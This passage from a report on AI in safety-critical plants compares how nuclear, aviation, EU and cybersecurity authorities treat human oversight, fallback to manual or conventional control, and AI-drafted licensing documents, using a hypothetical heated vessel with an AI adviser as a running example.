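Moving down the ladder should be quick and require no discussion, but a person should confirm that the cause is gone before any move back up. Otherwise, the vessel may return to full heat under a controller that still has the fault.

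One failure can also move the vessel down several steps at once. If the adviser, the learned controller and the old controller share a power supply, losing it takes the vessel straight from full automation to manual control. The owner can apply the single failure criterion to the ladder by finding the mode each such failure leads to and checking that the people, displays and controls for that mode are already in place. Disconnecting the supply in a drill, with the heater off and the liquid cool, can show whether the drawings missed a connection.

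## What regulators and operators now require of AI in critical systems

Regulators and security agencies have begun to set out what they expect of AI in reactors, aircraft and industrial plants. Few of their texts are binding so far, and they differ on what must still work when the AI fails. US nuclear plants widely use AI to search and draft documents, but people still make the operating decisions.

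### Three nuclear regulators on advisers

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the text that comes closest to covering the heated vessel's AI adviser. They describe it as neither requirements nor guidance, so it does not oblige a plant's owner to do anything.

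Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the regulators ask whether people have time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. If so, they want a robust checking process. If not, either the AI has to work properly or "other more robust components or systems" have to limit the harm.

If a vessel's owner has already used the time an AI adviser saves to justify a smaller crew, the operator still decides what to do but has no real chance to check the advice. The owner then needs a more robust backup, even though the adviser controls nothing.

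The regulators discuss a similar case, in which a nuclear operator wants an AI system in the control room to help with decisions. No standard specifically covers this, so the regulators would expect the operator to find the existing standards that apply, such as those on control rooms and safety software, identify what those standards miss because of the AI, and deal with the remaining risk. A conventional system that existing standards fully cover could help manage that risk.

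According to the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, there is no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, and for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety. They advise making sure that a failure is tolerable or that more robust systems can handle it. The single failure criterion leads to much the same position.

The regulators also warn that someone who trusts an AI completely may stop monitoring it and is then "no longer an effective backup". They want developers to work out how people will recognise the need to intervene, how control will pass to them, and when it can return to the AI. They suggest keeping a minimum qualification level for jobs that AI assists, but do not suggest timing a crew with the AI switched off.

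In one example, an AI with no control over the reactor reviews maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some tasks. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demands on its protection system. If similar advice made the vessel overheat twice as often, the emergency cooling system would have twice as many chances to fail, even though nobody had changed that system.

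### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, so an adviser at a power company could be high-risk, but it does not list the vessel's chemical works.

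The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The liquid keeps heating after the operator stops the vessel's adviser, so the operator still has to diagnose the fault and start a pump. Article 14 gives the operator the means to reject the advice, but it does not require evidence that the operator could then manage alone. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but somebody trained to supervise an AI may still be unable to run the process without it.

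Freedom to override is also weak evidence that people will do so when they should, as the experiment with dermatology doctors showed.

The article requires a separate human check only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must then confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no such rule for advice about a power station or water supply.

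Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits. Both make backup optional and leave the choice of method to the provider. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to test whether human oversight works.

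### Aviation

In European aviation, the AI Act takes effect through the industry's own rules. On 10 November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, it prepares the industry for AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. EASA plans a second proposal to connect these specifications to the rules for each field of aviation, and they are not binding until it completes that work.

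EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, classifies AI systems by the human's role. A Level 1 system supports people's decisions, as the vessel's adviser does. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may run with little or no real-time human involvement.

The agency recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants people to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question would have been useful for the 737 MAX, but it is meant for early discussions and sets no standard that applicants must meet.

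EASA also links the evidence it expects to how far people rely on a tool. If an aviation organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification. Otherwise, it should have a qualification that matches the risk. A manufacturer therefore benefits from claiming that a person checks everything. That claim should be tested, because a crew that reads the advice and agrees with it has not verified it independently.

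In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its framework will initially limit how critical an AI system's task can be, and will not allow certified systems to keep learning in service. Manufacturers must retrain systems offline and release new versions through controlled changes. This keeps crews from facing a system that behaves differently from the one they trained with. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approval before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that people can override.

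The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. It objects to any rule that could seem to give AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. EASA is nevertheless preparing for more automation. Its latest concept paper, from June 2026, explores Level 3 operations in which, according to EASA, the human may be remote or absent. Manual backup is then impossible for part of the operation, so the fallback has to be another automatic system, such as the simple trusted controller in run-time assurance.

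### Industrial plants

Cybersecurity agencies give the fullest advice on fallback. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in the United States and six other countries. It covers the vessel directly, because operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

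The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to "revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. They say owners should set thresholds in advance for returning to systems without AI, and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and emergency procedures. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the plant's network, as with the vessel's one-way link.

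For contracts, CISA and its partners suggest asking whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and giving the plant's operator control over switching AI features off. A model that runs on site would keep working through a suspension like that of Claude Fable 5. They also say vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, which would help an owner whose adviser has the same fault as everyone else's.

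The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses, but do not specify how often people should practise or how quickly they should be able to take over.

Their worked example shows how easily an owner can overlook this. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It will call the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. None of these figures measures how well staff could spot a failing generator without the AI. The company names only one risk, replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could do more damage.

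CISA also notes that current international AI standards are mostly suited to office-type computing. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, is closer to industrial needs. It discusses AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The vessel has a conventional protection system of this kind around its learned controller. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it sets no requirements.

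### The texts compared

| Text | Legal force | Scope | Fallback | Evidence that people can act unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | None | AI in nuclear applications | The failure should be tolerable, or more robust systems should mitigate it | Not requested; suggests training and minimum qualifications |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI | People can override or stop the system; backup plans are optional | Not required; people need the means to intervene |
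| EASA's framework, including NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | AI in aviation, at first for assistance and teaming | Override and recovery | Authorities may ask whether the human role is realistic |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | AI and functional safety | Conventional safety functions are one approach | Not required |
| CISA | Voluntary | AI in industrial control and other operational technology | Return to conventional automation or manual operation | Not requested; recommends keeping up manual skills |

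Older NRC guidance is more demanding. It generally calls for evidence that a credited manual action is feasible and reliable, whether or not the crew has an AI adviser. But an owner could run all the trials with the adviser's screen on. Regulators could close this gap without a new theory of AI by requiring some trials with the adviser off and others with it giving wrong advice.

### AI at US reactors in 2026

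The Russian news report *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* summarises an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum. In 2026, almost all of the 94 operating US reactors could use AI in their work, and most had started to. The tools search large archives, draft reports for government agencies and look for past solutions to similar problems. Nuclearn, a supplier, says it works with more than 65 US companies.

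Another supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August 2026. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way for plant operators to find information in very large collections of documents. At Diablo Canyon in California, the owner aimed to use a similar search tool to cut the time for finding documents from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

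Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Power Magazine that general-purpose language models had trouble with the nuclear industry's acronyms and unusual words, and made things up. In 2025 his company used 53 million pages of public NRC documents to teach its model the industry's terms and rules. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA also cites the records behind each answer so that staff can check them. Checkable sources are valuable, but the dermatology doctors accepted wrong answers most often when a source seemed to support them.

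These tools are not connected to the plant's controls, which removes the most direct route to an accident, but their advice can still cause one. If a technician asks such an assistant which grease to use in the vessel's emergency pumps, gets the wrong answer and packs both pumps with the wrong grease, the AI has caused a common-cause failure. If technicians at 20 sites ask the same question, pumps at all 20 may have the same fault. The three nuclear regulators warn in general terms of common-cause failure in AI systems that serve several reactor sites.

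The IEEE Spectrum investigation also links the spread of AI to a shortage of people with deep nuclear knowledge, as experienced staff leave. An AI assistant can preserve some of what those staff wrote down, but it also makes it easier to run a plant with people who have never had to find answers themselves. They would have to work without the assistant if it failed.

### Closer to the control room

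Public evidence of AI advisers in reactor control rooms is thin. In 2024 the three nuclear regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety applications as limited, with much of the activity still in research. Two US projects resemble parts of the vessel's adviser:

- PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory, identifies and diagnoses faults. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the laboratory plans to offer it to new plants and is also considering older ones.
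- ThermalLimits.ai forecasts the thermal limits of boiling-water reactors while they run. Its developer, Blue Wave AI Labs, worked on it with the reactor owners Constellation and Southern Nuclear and shared an IAEA innovation award with them, according to American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

Neither report mentions a regulator approving the tool as a basis for safety decisions. CISA notes that vendors of electricity network devices have begun to build AI into them, including models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave. On EASA's expected dates, AI in cockpits will mainly give advice over the next decade.

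Some officials want much more automation. According to 404 Media, a US energy official told an IAEA symposium that future plants might need less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, called this a concerted move away from human control and said it had no precedent in other safety-critical fields. The claim about precedent is debatable, because protection systems have long acted without people. But operators who intervene so rarely would get little practice for times when they have to take over completely.

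In the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), the researcher Le Blanc calls AI a "natural progression" for some parts of plant operation but expects plants will still need people to operate them. Lauderdale also expects people to keep making operating decisions for the foreseeable future, because the risks are high and regulation is strict.

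### The dispute over licensing documents

Critics have concentrated on using language models to write reactor licence applications, which looks much safer than using them to control a plant. In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to this use mainly because they consider the paperwork itself to be safety work. They also see a commercial motive. They say AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028, although a reactor often takes 10 to 20 years to develop and a large one supplies only about one gigawatt.

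For example, the analyst who wrote the vessel's single failure analysis had to trace thermometer 1's cable to fill in the table, and only then found that a fire in the heater's cabinet would disable the thermometer. A language model trained on hundreds of earlier analyses could produce a complete and convincing table without anybody tracing the cable, so the owner would lack the knowledge the table is supposed to record.

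The industry replies that people remain in charge and that the deadlines are impossible to meet without AI. A presidential order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors, and Lauderdale, whose company sells such tools, argues in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that AI will be essential to meeting this limit. Guerra and Khlaaf quote a statement in which Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, describes its AI drafts as "ready for review and refinement" by licensing engineers. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) presents a trial with Microsoft and the company Everstar as a successful demonstration.

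Engineers make mistakes too, including the missed single failures that the NRC warned about in 1997. A model that searches every drawing might have found some of them. The strongest case for AI is therefore as a second reader that looks for failures after engineers have done their own analysis. When the model writes the first draft, engineers have to catch errors in fluent text, and the medical studies give little reason to assume that they will. Supporters mainly advertise the time AI saves, which does not address the critics' objection. The industry could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in drafts and counting how many they find.

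### The NRC as regulator and user

The NRC must assess applicants' AI while adopting its own. In September 2024, its staff held a public workshop on how well existing rules fit AI, partly to prepare for safety reviews of future applications, according to NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that the agency was a few months from releasing a new AI strategy. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency needed to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and "how it could fail".

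The NRC itself uses AI cautiously. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the agency's official list has four AI uses, but each covers several projects, most of them still pilots. Staff already use one of the projects, SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using NRC documents. The agency is also exploring AI for licensing and inspections, and is training staff to challenge the results.

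If applicants draft with AI and reviewers check with it, both may miss the same errors. Atomic Canyon's model and SimplifAI both draw on NRC documents, so an outdated or mistaken document could mislead both the applicant and the reviewer. An NRC reviewer can check the applicant's analysis more independently by working through a calculation or tracing a cable before asking the chatbot.
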